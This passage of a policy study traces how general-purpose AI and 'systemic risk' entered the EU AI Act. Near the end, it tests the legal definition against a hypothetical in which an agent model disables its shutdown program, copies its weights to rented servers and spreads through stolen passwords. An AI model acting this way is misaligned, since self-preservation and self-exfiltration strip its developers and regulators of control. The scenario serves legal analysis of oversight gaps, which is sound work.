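They asked that developers of general purpose systems meet all the draft's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and tests of accuracy and robustness. They wanted these requirements to apply however a developer later supplied the system to its customers. The harms they named were extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, bias against Muslims and the leaking of personal data. They did not mention extinction, mass deaths or loss of control, although they wrote that manipulative, biased or discriminatory systems could have "devastating effects" on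 people.

FLI clearly influenced the letter. Both the four harms and the argument that one fault in a model can reappear in several hundred applications match FLI's own 2022 papers. The definition of general purpose AI came from an academic paper Uuk had co-written, and it covered systems able to do tasks "for which they were not intentionally and specifically trained", which reflects the old worry about unforeseen capabilities. The signatories also gave two DeepMind research systems as examples: MuZero, which had taught itself to play chess, Go and video games, and Gato, which could caption images, play games and control a robot arm. Neither is an obvious threat to privacy. They make more sense as examples if the concern is AI that can do more and more things, and the signatories did write that the trend towards "more general and capable systems is unmistakable".

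The letter also resolved the disagreement over who should have the duties. The rights groups had wanted more obligations for users, and FLI wanted them for developers. The signatories proposed dividing responsibility by each party's control, resources and capabilities. Developers would deal with faults in the model, because their customers cannot see how they designed it or make sense of the data behind it. Customers would deal with risks specific to their own use of the model, such as when a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan.

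Compared with its May proposal, FLI gained stricter duties for developers, since the joint letter drops the qualification "to the fullest extent possible", but gave up the demand for an outside check before sale. The letter includes human oversight among the high-risk requirements that developers would have to meet in full, but further down it lists oversight among the tasks for which users were best placed. A lawmaker who followed the later passage would have made a hospital or an employer responsible for overseeing the system, and they could do little about a model that resisted correction by its own developer.

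None of this seems to have troubled the Future of Life Institute, which still lists the letter among its key documents on the AI Act.

### The same rule from present harms alone

OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks after the letter. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that FLI and others had already pointed out the gap in the law in August 2021, and argues that ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". He doesn't mention existential risk in this account, and his examples of dangers are large-scale cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. When he wrote, the Act had been law for two years, so he had no amendment left to win, but FLI still had reason to stay on good terms with the officials who would enforce it.

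In April 2023 researchers and organisations with quite different views asked for developers to be covered. They were led by the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies, and the Distributed AI Research Institute. More than fifty people and organisations signed their brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). One of the lead authors told Tech Policy Press that discussion of the brief had begun before ChatGPT came out (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*).

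Gebru and colleagues based their case on harms that researchers had already documented. Models produced hate speech against minorities and repeated people's phone numbers, addresses and medical records. A company might collect images through mass surveillance, and a facial recognition tool that relied on them might misidentify criminal suspects from a racial minority. Gebru and colleagues called such risks "inherently systemic", meaning that they affected whole populations as well as individuals. Customers could not remove these risks later because they came from the original data and design.

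Gebru and colleagues therefore wanted regulation "throughout the entire product cycle", including data collection and the development and testing of the model, whereas FLI's 2022 proposals concerned systems about to go on the market. They were concerned about issues such as consent, copyright and biased data, but a law that let officials examine development would also be useful to people who feared what a model might do before its release.

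Gebru and colleagues also attacked a loophole in the text member states agreed in December 2022. A developer could avoid its duties by stating in the instructions that customers must not use the system for high-risk purposes, as long as it had no good reason to expect misuse. They compared such statements to privacy notices that nobody reads. The objection applies equally to catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants to attack a power grid will ignore the instructions.

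AlgorithmWatch, which had helped draft the 2021 statement, signed the brief too, but it refused to support FLI's March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. AlgorithmWatch said warnings that such AI might end humanity were "devoid of any foundation". It still wanted the law to cover general purpose models from the development stage onwards.

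People on the other side of that argument also signed, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence warning about extinction the following month, and several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the technology's long-term effects. The document did not mention the risk they feared most, which other signatories considered a distraction.

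FLI did not need to invent a concern for rights to defend its central demand, because people who rejected its view of the future also wanted the rules to cover developers, and they had good reasons. We cannot infer FLI's motives from this, but a group can have one main reason for wanting a rule and still be sincere about its other reasons.

However, the reasons given for a rule affect what people expect it to do. When Gebru and colleagues explained how regulators should evaluate a model, their main example was bias, which they wanted tested across groups of people, kinds of stereotype and national contexts. They did not suggest testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or whether it would try to avoid being switched off. But they warned against fixing narrow tests in law while the science was unsettled, which left room for others to propose such tests. The rule that all these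 groups supported established who was responsible for a model but left open most of what they would have to look for.

### Agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) had recommended this kind of cooperation three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The paper addressed the division between people who focus on AI's present harms and those who focus on its long-term dangers. Stix was coordinating the Commission's expert group on AI at the time, and Maas worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

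Stix and Maas borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies could support because they did not have to agree on where rights come from. Stix and Maas thought this approach suited urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute would not end soon. Officials would also find it easier to act on one proposal from a united group than on several from divided groups. The resulting rules would be worth having whether or not AI advanced much further.

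That last advantage is a legitimate reason to leave extinction out of a legislative proposal. If FLI had justified its rule by predicting extremely capable AI, lawmakers who doubted the prediction could have rejected the rule too. FLI may not have had this paper in mind, but its 2022 campaign followed the same logic.

Stix and Maas also listed weaknesses of such agreements. An agreement may be so vague that it commits nobody to anything, though the October letter largely avoided this by naming particular requirements in the draft. An agreement may also stop people from having a debate that would have led to a better policy, or break down when a question comes up that the parties never discussed.

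The joint campaigns were vulnerable because supporters of a broad definition of general purpose AI had different concerns. Gebru and colleagues wanted the definition to include fairly mundane statistical models, such as ones that predict health risks from hospital records or help to allocate welfare benefits. FLI's 2022 definition was also broad, but FLI mainly feared the most capable systems. If lawmakers reserved the strictest duties for a few very powerful models, people worried about catastrophe would lose little protection, while someone refused a benefit because of a crude model would lose a good deal.

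### Fenner's study of the two camps

Lisa Sophie Fenner, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, has studied how civil society groups tried to influence the AI Act and why they chose the issues they did. She analysed policy and campaign documents, drawing on research into interest group strategies and framing, the way groups present a problem. An early version of the study, *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, found a split among the groups in Brussels. Traditional digital rights organisations treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue, while newer organisations devoted to AI called for mitigating existential risks. Fenner attributes the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors.

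Fenner presented a revised version of the study in July 2026 but has not yet published it. Fenner (2026) now compares two very active organisations, one from each side. It describes the newer groups as based in the United States and concerned with "existential and systemic risks", a description that fits FLI well.

Her finding partly contradicts the idea that such groups avoided existential language. It counts against any claim that they concealed their concern from the public, and FLI's forum thread and its open letter on a pause support her on this. But the October letter and FLI's own papers of that year contain no such language. A researcher who reads the campaign material together with the legislative papers can correctly conclude that FLI wanted to reduce existential risk, even though it did not use the term when it proposed amendments.

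The split looks less sharp in the joint letters than in Fenner's description. She argues that civil society has so little room to influence EU law that one idea of risk is likely to win out over the other. In 2022, however, both camps put their demands in a single letter without having to give up much. Her prediction better fits later events, such as the 2025 dispute over the place of fundamental rights in the Code of Practice, when there was a specific list of risks to fight over.

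Her explanation is plausible for the choice of issues. A network like EDRi needs positions that many member organisations can accept, and most of those members have worked on privacy or discrimination for years. FLI has no such membership and can take up the problems its leaders and donors consider most important. But structure and money explain less about the choice of words. FLI had the same mission in January 2022, when its staff wrote about existential risk for effective altruists, as in October, when it signed a letter to Parliament about bias and personal data. In October it was addressing a different audience, and doing so alongside different groups.

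## Systemic risk: how the term entered the AI Act in 2023

The adopted AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general purpose AI for models "with systemic risk". The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such category, and neither did the amendments that FLI and the rights groups put forward in 2022. Negotiators added it in the last weeks of 2023. The documents are fairly clear about this timing but much less clear about who suggested the category.

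### Rules for uses and rules for models

Governments take turns to chair the Council for six months, and three in succession rewrote the rules on general purpose AI. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, by Cornelia Kutterer, who studies AI regulation at Grenoble, traces the changes. Slovenia's text of November 2021 explicitly excluded general purpose systems. In 2022 France gave them their own title in the Act and applied some of the high-risk duties to them when customers used them for high-risk purposes. The Czech Republic kept that extension in the negotiating position that governments adopted on 6 December 2022, but left the details for the Commission to write later. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes the Czech text as stricter than the French one, with all the high-risk duties applying. Kutterer thinks that leaving the details until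 later mainly spared the governments a clash, because their views were diverging.

The French and Czech texts both regulated a model only if someone might use it in a high-risk area. By June 2023, Parliament had been able to take account of ChatGPT. Its text introduced the term "foundation model" for what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model, and Article 28b placed duties on every provider of one, regardless of how customers used it. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable dangers to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with help from independent experts.

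The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reprints the article, which also required "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research, means that a system does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. Parliament had therefore voted for a legal duty against loss of control, listed among other technical qualities. The word probably got there through some contact with safety researchers. Parliament also wanted a new AI Office to issue guidelines on when the training of a foundation model counts as "a large training run", which was the beginning of a size threshold. Its text did not yet include a tier for systemic risk.

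### FLI's paper of July 2023

Brakel and Uuk wrote their July paper for the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of a law. They asked that outside assessors consider "systemic risks to society as a whole, including democracy and the rule of law" before a general purpose system went on sale. They also drafted a recital, an explanatory paragraph with no legal force of its own, stating that systems with emergent capabilities could do "significant systemic harms".

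They drew on two quite different sources for the term "systemic risks". In one passage they wanted to add society as a whole to the definition of significant risk, so that the law would cover systemic risks "as in the recently adopted Digital Services Act". In another they included "systemic risks" in a list of what auditors should test for, with a footnote citing a paper by the safety researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on societal-scale risks from AI. The paper opens by mentioning risks of extinction. A Commission official would probably have recognised the reference to the Digital Services Act but not looked at the footnote.

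In the paper, Brakel and Uuk also warned that AI could help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply, but they called this a threat to national security and did not describe it as systemic. Their list for auditors includes weaponisation, dangerous capabilities and systemic risks as separate items. In July 2023, then, FLI was mostly using the term "systemic risk" for harm to democracy and public life, which continued its 2022 campaign on harm to "society at large". It had not yet applied the term to weapons.

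Brakel and Uuk wrote more openly about loss of control than FLI had in its 2022 papers. They warned that "technical alignment failures" could make models do harm inadvertently, and they wanted the law to cover systems that plan over long periods. They also wanted developers to give the authorities information on release plans for systems still under development. The paper contains no computing threshold. Brakel and Uuk disliked Parliament's separate class of foundation models because companies might keep European firms from building on their systems to avoid being placed in that class. They preferred the Council's single class. Their objection was to sorting models by how companies sell them, so FLI could have supported sorting them by capability without contradicting itself, but it did not propose this in July.

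### The Spanish tiers

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to reconcile a Council text about uses with a Parliament text about models. One way was to put heavy duties on a few models and light ones on the rest. The Future Society, which had signed the October 2022 letter with FLI, published a plan of this kind on 27 September, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). It sorted the market into more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, about 14 providers of ordinary general purpose models and about 10 providers of cutting-edge ones, with duties that increased at each step. The dividing line was how general a model's capabilities were, which regulators could estimate from the amount of computing used in training until someone found a better measure.

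Within a month the Spanish presidency circulated a paper that also had three tiers and used computing power as a criterion. Its contents are known from a critical response, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), which an industry association published with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies. Under the Spanish proposal, all foundation models would face transparency duties. "Very capable" ones, identified by computing power, would also undergo external red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A further tier covered widely used general purpose systems, identified by their number of business or retail users. The Future Society's plan had no such tier, but EU laws on online platforms do count users.

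Another proposal that month was explicitly about catastrophic risk. Bas (2023) wrote *RCG Position Paper* for the policy group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("global catastrophic risks"). He cited the safety literature throughout and proposed a category called "frontier models" for models that might pose "severe risks to public safety". The initial threshold would be 10^24 training operations, which seven existing models exceeded. Independent evaluators would look for dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or replicating without human help.

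An agreement on tiers seemed likely after the trilogue meeting of 24 October, according to Taylor Wessing. On the same day the European AI Forum rejected the computing test but proposed that developers of closed models should have a system for mitigating risks, "also covering possible systemic risks". The forum may have taken the phrase from the Spanish paper or from the Digital Services Act. By October, people with no apparent interest in extinction risk were applying it to AI models, as Gebru and colleagues had in April when they called such models' risks "inherently systemic".

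### The objections of November

In mid-November, Mangin's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that several governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed the Spanish tiers. By then, models in the strict tier were called "high-impact". Parliament's officials walked out of the talks over the attempt to change course, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023).

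On 18 November Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is an informal document for floating a position. They wanted the law to regulate applications of AI "and not the technology as such". Developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents on a model's capabilities, limits and test results. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could consider them if developers repeatedly broke the codes over some observation period. The three governments expressly opposed a two-tier approach.

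Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei had said three days earlier that leaving the rules to later acts might end the deadlock, but that he did not want this. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* concluded that a compromise on tiers was becoming less likely.

The objection that the law should regulate applications rather than models has some force. A language model does little harm in a travel brochure but might do a lot in a hospital, and the hospital knows which patients it is treating. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* made the same case in October 2023 and added that a model's size or popularity does not predict its risk. But rules on applications work only if a regulator can supervise whoever applies the model, and a group trying to make a nerve agent won't comply with them. Kutterer answered the charge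 that the tiers abandoned the law's risk-based approach by pointing out that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use. Even the three governments wanted their codes to secure foundation models "against abuse", and so conceded that some of the danger can be dealt with only in the model.

The other argument was that heavy rules might stop European companies from catching up with American ones. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, attributed the non-paper to pressure from Aleph Alpha and its French rival Mistral. This is plausible, but the one statement with Aleph Alpha's name on it was less hostile to regulation than the non-paper. It accepted compulsory external red-teaming and independent audits for closed models. Either the companies asked for lighter rules in private, or the governments had their own reasons.

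Two replies came from groups worried about catastrophe. Brakel and Uuk had argued in July that computing power, data and talent would decide Europe's position in AI, since OpenAI had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom. They also cited commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5 per cent a year. The aviation example shows that an industry can grow under strict safety rules, although airlines did not have to catch up with a foreign rival that had a long lead.

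The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Parliament's Article 28b, which it considered the strictest version under discussion. It assumed five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation that the model fails once, and paperwork. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the estimated cost was about 820,000 euros, or 1.34 per cent of the investment, and the percentage was lower for larger models.

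| Training operations | Models between this level and the next | Their developers | Investment per model | Compliance cost as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 8 | Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | 2 | OpenAI, Inflection (unconfirmed) | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | 0 | none | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The percentages look more favourable than they should, because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips as investment in a single model, and a company can reuse the chips for the next one. The list of developers is a better argument, because it includes no European company. A threshold at any of these levels would have left Mistral and Aleph Alpha outside the strict tier at the time, though both could still object that they hoped to reach that tier.

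### From the Commission's compromise to the deal

On 19 November, the day after the non-paper, the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers and introduced codes of practice for models "with systemic risks". The strict tier had been for "very capable" models in the October documents and "high-impact" models in mid-November, but from then on it was called systemic risk.

The compromise gave codes to the governments that wanted them and to Google, which had asked in October for the Commission to draw one up with industry for "the most advanced AI models", while Parliament kept binding duties in the law itself. The compromise is clearest in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note in which the Spanish presidency sent a revised version to the governments on 28 November. Developers could follow an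 approved code to show that they met their duties. If they chose not to, they would have to satisfy the Commission in some other way, and the Commission could fine them or withdraw a model from the market. The non-paper had offered nothing comparable. The revised version did not include Parliament's requirement of corrigibility or any other duty on developers to keep a model correctable.

The draft's stated reason for singling out these models was that their "outputs may not be known and understood at the moment of its development", an argument FLI had been making since its 2022 papers. The definition of systemic risk that followed read more like standard EU single-market law. It covered serious harm to society as a whole as well as to products, services and capital, and it gave public health, public policy and national security as examples of what might be at risk. Products, services and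 capital move freely in the single market, and the EU treaties use "public policy" and "public health" for grounds on which a government may restrict that movement.

A model would fall into the category if it had high-impact capabilities, defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The presidency proposed to presume that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations had such capabilities. It also proposed a separate route into the category for any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

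The ambassadors of the member states were due to discuss the compromise on 1 December, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported. The last political trilogue opened on 6 December, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Kutterer based her account of it on a draft from 7 December that had leaked to the press. Comparing that draft with the presidency's note shows what changed in the final days:

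- The threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25.
- The number of business users became one of several factors for the Commission to weigh.
- The definition now mentioned fundamental rights, and public security replaced national security.
- The Commission would update the threshold through delegated acts, which Parliament can block. The presidency had wanted implementing acts, which give governments more say.

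Most of these changes favoured Parliament, and the one on fundamental rights also suited the rights groups. National security may have been dropped because the treaties reserve it for the member states. The leaked draft also had a recital on weapons, control problems and self-replicating models. The note of 28 November had recitals on platform law, but none on these subjects.

### Counting operations

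The threshold is measured in the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. A company that runs 10,000 chips for about 116 days, with each chip performing 100 trillion useful operations a second, reaches 10^25. Several contributors to the debate mistook this total for a speed, including the European AI Forum, which described the unit as operations per second.

The Future Society reported that people in the negotiations had suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. Kutterer gives the same range but cites The Future Society for it, so the range rests on a single source. A threshold of 10^21 would have covered GPT-3, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, and many smaller models. The presidency's draft of 28 November used 10^26, which would have left the strict tier empty at first. The final threshold covered GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

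The idea of using such a number came from research on how to govern dangerous AI. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper on threats to public safety, calls it "one simple approach" to say that any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 operations might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The reasoning was that more computing tends to produce more capable models, and no broadly capable model so far seemed dangerous enough to need such rules, so a threshold somewhat above the existing models would cover the first ones that might be. Parliament had already asked for guidelines on large training runs, so the general idea was circulating in Brussels before the paper came out.

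The idea of a compute threshold may also have come from the United States. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Spanish presidency used the same figure four weeks later. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that the American order has since been revoked, while the EU's presumption based on training compute is in force.

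Negotiators changed the threshold's purpose when they lowered it to 10^25. *Frontier AI Regulation* offered its threshold as a guess about where danger might begin, while the AI Act uses the lower one to identify models about as capable as the best ones available, whether or not anyone has shown that they are dangerous. Kutterer complained that she could not tell how "high-impact capabilities" related to "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", or why the threshold was lower. Negotiators most likely lowered it for political reasons, since Parliament would have found it hard to defend a strict tier that covered no models.

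Computing power was attractive as a legal test because a company has to plan and pay for the chips before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the duties will apply. Bas added that computing power is easy to measure and possible to monitor. There was also no agreed test of dangerous capabilities, as Google admitted when it recommended performance tests but called them "very nascent". Negotiators could also agree that a model had used 10^25 operations even if some of them doubted that AI could help to destroy humanity.

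Google's objection was the best: the threshold treats two models trained with the same amount of computing alike, even if only one was carefully tested. Google also warned that small models might be dangerous and that better algorithms were making large ones unnecessary. Bas himself gave the example of narrow models for drug discovery, which need little computing and could pose significant risks. Kutterer also expected better algorithms to make the threshold less useful over time. *Beyond Training* lists ways to build a highly capable model while staying below the threshold, such as expanding an existing model or using more computing on each answer, which does not count toward it.

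The drafters addressed some of these problems by making the threshold a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the threshold as one of several ways to identify models with systemic risk, and the most concrete. This flexibility addresses the complaint that compute is not the same as risk. It helps less with small dangerous models, because the Commission would first have to find out about them, and a narrow model would not count as general purpose.

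### Who brought the term in

Kutterer traces the structure of the rules to two existing EU laws. The Digital Services Act puts basic duties on all platforms and heavier ones on the very largest, and the AI Act does the same with models. The right to contest the classification resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the biggest technology companies as "gatekeepers". Under the Digital Services Act, a company has to go to court to contest its classification. She also notes that the Commission had used codes of conduct for a decade, on subjects such as hate speech and disinformation.

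The draft of 28 November supports her. Its phrase "significant impact on the internal market" and its figure of 10,000 business users both match the Digital Markets Act's test for gatekeepers, so the drafters very probably took them from that law. They also wrote that a model built into a very large platform should normally count as complying with the AI Act if the platform complied with the Digital Services Act. They evidently thought that the systemic risks in those two laws overlapped.

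FLI's July paper predates all the autumn drafts, but it is weak evidence that FLI supplied the term. FLI itself credited the term to the Digital Services Act. The phrase the paper shares with the November definition, "society as a whole", is too common to identify an author. The compromise also lacks FLI's main demand, an outside check before sale, which would probably be there if FLI had guided the drafting.

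The computing threshold is much more clearly linked to safety research. But the people who argued for it in Brussels that autumn called their category "frontier" or "Type-II" models, while FLI, which did write about systemic risk, had not asked for a threshold. The Commission's compromise combined the term and the threshold. On present evidence, officials most likely took the term from platform law and the threshold from safety researchers, either directly or through the American order. They had reason to listen to such researchers, since the Commission's president had quoted a warning about extinction in a speech that September. Kutterer similarly thinks that the debate about existential risk, the similarity to the Digital Services Act and the shortage of time all probably played a part.

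Other attributions are less reliable. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* credits the Commission with the tiered approach, but Spain had proposed tiers a month before the Commission's compromise, and The Future Society had proposed them even earlier. Kutterer credits the "Center for AI Governance", apparently the Centre for the Governance of AI, with suggesting regulation by computing power, but her footnote cites a study of how much computing power developers had used over the years.

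Earlier drafts of the Commission's compromise would help most to settle the matter. If an official was already writing about AI models with systemic risk before July 2023, FLI's paper cannot have been the origin. If the term first appeared in a draft shortly after a meeting with FLI or The Future Society, their influence would be much more likely, especially if the draft repeated one of their unusual phrases or mistakes. People can request these drafts, lobbyists' submissions and minutes of meetings under the EU's rules on access to documents. For the threshold, researchers would need to know who proposed 10^25 between 28 November and 7 December, and why. Interviews could fill some of the gaps, provided that researchers put the same questions separately to people from the Commission, the Spanish government and Parliament, since each might want to claim credit.

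## What the legal definition covers: a loss-of-control scenario tested against the text

Companies now have to work with the definition of systemic risk that Parliament and the Council adopted, a single sentence in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. Its scope also depends on the definitions of a general-purpose AI model and of high-impact capabilities, in Articles 3(63) and 3(64), and on the rules for classifying models in Article 51. Article 55 sets out what the provider of a model classified as having systemic risk must do.

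Article 51 sorts models by how capable they are, not by what harm a particular model might cause. The definition in Article 3(65) starts to matter once a model is in the strict tier, because its provider then has to look for systemic risks and reduce them. A danger can therefore fall outside the law either because the model is outside the tier or because the danger doesn't fit the definition.

### An escaped model

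Suppose a company sells access in the EU to a language model it trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The model works as an agent, meaning it uses software tools and carries out long tasks by itself. Engineers try to shut it down in the middle of a task. Without being told to, the model disables their shutdown program, copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto rented servers, and continues working there. It then finds stolen passwords online and spreads to other businesses' computers, also without being told to.

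The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems. An ordinary language model easily meets this test. Recital 98 of the final text (Council of the European Union, 2024) adds a rule of thumb that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, for example by predicting missing words. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but this company is already selling its model.

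High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, still gives that threshold. The company used three times as much computation, so its model meets this part of the definition, at least until the company objects. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will qualify. Under Recital 112, companies are expected to know this before training ends.

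The company can object in the same notification by showing that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the objection must be based on the model's capabilities. This could become a weakness in the law, because the definition compares each model with the best current ones, which keep improving. A company whose model was two years behind could truthfully say that it no longer matched the most advanced, although a rival's better model does not make it easier to shut down. Article 51 also tells the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". People worried about catastrophe would prefer a threshold that stayed at the level where danger begins.

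Evidence of the escape would presumably defeat the company's objection. But the company would normally object before release, when the only evidence would be test results.

### The four phrases of Article 3(65)

The definition begins with its most difficult phrase, a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Read strictly, this covers only dangers unique to the most advanced models. The spread to other computers probably passes even this test, because renting servers, finding passwords and getting a large model running somewhere new takes considerable skill. Resistance to shutdown is more doubtful, because it is a tendency rather than a capability and a fairly weak model might have it too.

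Under the strict reading, a risk could also drop out of the definition just as it became more widespread, because it was specific to the best models one year and common to cheap ones the next. It makes more sense to require only that high capabilities create the risk or make it notably worse. The examples in recital 110 support this looser reading, since they include discrimination and disinformation, which plenty of unremarkable models can produce. The whole example meets the definition on the looser reading, but on the strict one it is unclear whether the resistance to shutdown would qualify by itself.

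Next, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", through the model's reach or through harm to people's health, safety or rights, to public security or to "the society as a whole". An escaped model that disrupted businesses in several member states would meet this condition. Oddly, deaths count towards systemic risk only through their effect on the market. In practice, any event that killed large numbers of Europeans would disrupt the market, and extinction would end it, so the condition excludes little that matters here. It might exclude an escaped model that only damaged a power grid on another continent.

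The negative effects must be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", and this scenario meets that requirement. A provider can hardly call control problems or self-replication unforeseeable when recital 110 names both, even if its own tests showed neither. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also gives "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" as an example of systemic risk. A low probability isn't an excuse by itself, because Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. Foreseeability would be harder to establish for a danger that no one had yet described.

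Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Article 3 does not define the value chain, but the term usually means the series of businesses from the developer, through the firms that build on its model, to their customers. A bias in a model spreads along this chain because it appears in every product built on the model. The escaped model spreads through stolen passwords to firms that may never have bought anything from its developer, and a court could decide that those firms are outside the value chain. The developer's opponents could answer that the same resistance to shutdown exists in every customer's copy, or that the companies renting out servers belong to the chain. The result is unclear from the wording alone, but Recital 110 supports coverage, since the drafters would have had little reason to mention self-replication if a model that copied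 itself could not satisfy the definition.

### The language of alignment research

The European Commission's online copy of *Recital 110* uses vocabulary from alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk that models make copies of themselves or train other models. It also names a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools as factors that influence systemic risk. Together, these phrases describe most of what happens in the example.

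The drafters attributed the concerns to "international approaches", which had "so far identified the need to pay attention" to them. The phrase about control appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and more than two dozen countries agreed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The drafters could include it as language governments had already accepted, without relying on safety researchers or lobbying groups. The declaration also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but neither "catastrophic" nor "extinction" appears in the recital.

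The largest harm it does name, listed last, is a chain reaction that might harm as much as "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Destroying a city of three million people would be a catastrophe, but it would kill fewer than one in two thousand of the people alive today.

The recital's phrase about a city is unlikely to set a legal limit on the scale of harm covered. The recital introduces its examples with the words "include, but are not limited to", and the phrase describes only one of these examples, the chain reaction. Article 3(65) refers to society as a whole, and an article prevails over a recital. The European Commission also gave no upper limit when it explained systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm". So the definition covers human extinction if the other elements are met, but it gives a company no particular reason to consider extinction.

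That omission could affect how much a company does to prevent a disaster. Suppose a safeguard removes a one-in-a-million chance of one. The safeguard saves three lives on average if the disaster would kill a city of three million, and 8,000 if it would kill eight billion people, not counting the generations who would never be born. A company that takes the recital's largest example as its worst case could reasonably decide against an expensive safeguard that the larger death toll would justify. Article 3(65) also leaves out whether humanity could recover from a harm, which matters most to people concerned with existential risk.

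### The duties that follow

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, on the website that FLI runs about the Act, gives the company four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level" that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
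- to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks.

Recital 114 says the evaluations should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market, and either the company or outsiders may carry them out. The company would have to test for resistance to shutdown if the state of the art includes such a test. The Act leaves it to others to establish whether it does. The duty to mitigate is also general. The law sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and it doesn't include Parliament's corrigibility requirement, so companies have no duty to keep a model easy to correct. The company could mitigate the risk by restricting the model's tools, monitoring it more closely or deciding not to sell it. The Code of Practice makes some of these choices more specific.

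The reporting duty starts late because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. None of these has happened when the model disables the shutdown program or when it copies itself to rented servers. The company would probably have to report only after the model had entered other businesses' computers and exposed personal data or done serious damage. A warning would be most useful to the authorities at the first stage, while the model was still on the company's own machines. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason, but Article 55 has no similar provision.

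The cybersecurity duty comes closer to preventing the escape. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, the circumvention of safety measures and theft, and recommends securing the weights and the servers. Its phrase "malicious use or attacks" suggests that the drafters had human opponents in mind. But a limit on how much data can leave a server makes it harder for either a thief or the model itself to copy the weights elsewhere. Passwords and locked doors help less, because the agent needs legitimate access to some of the company's systems to do its work.

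### If only the company uses the model

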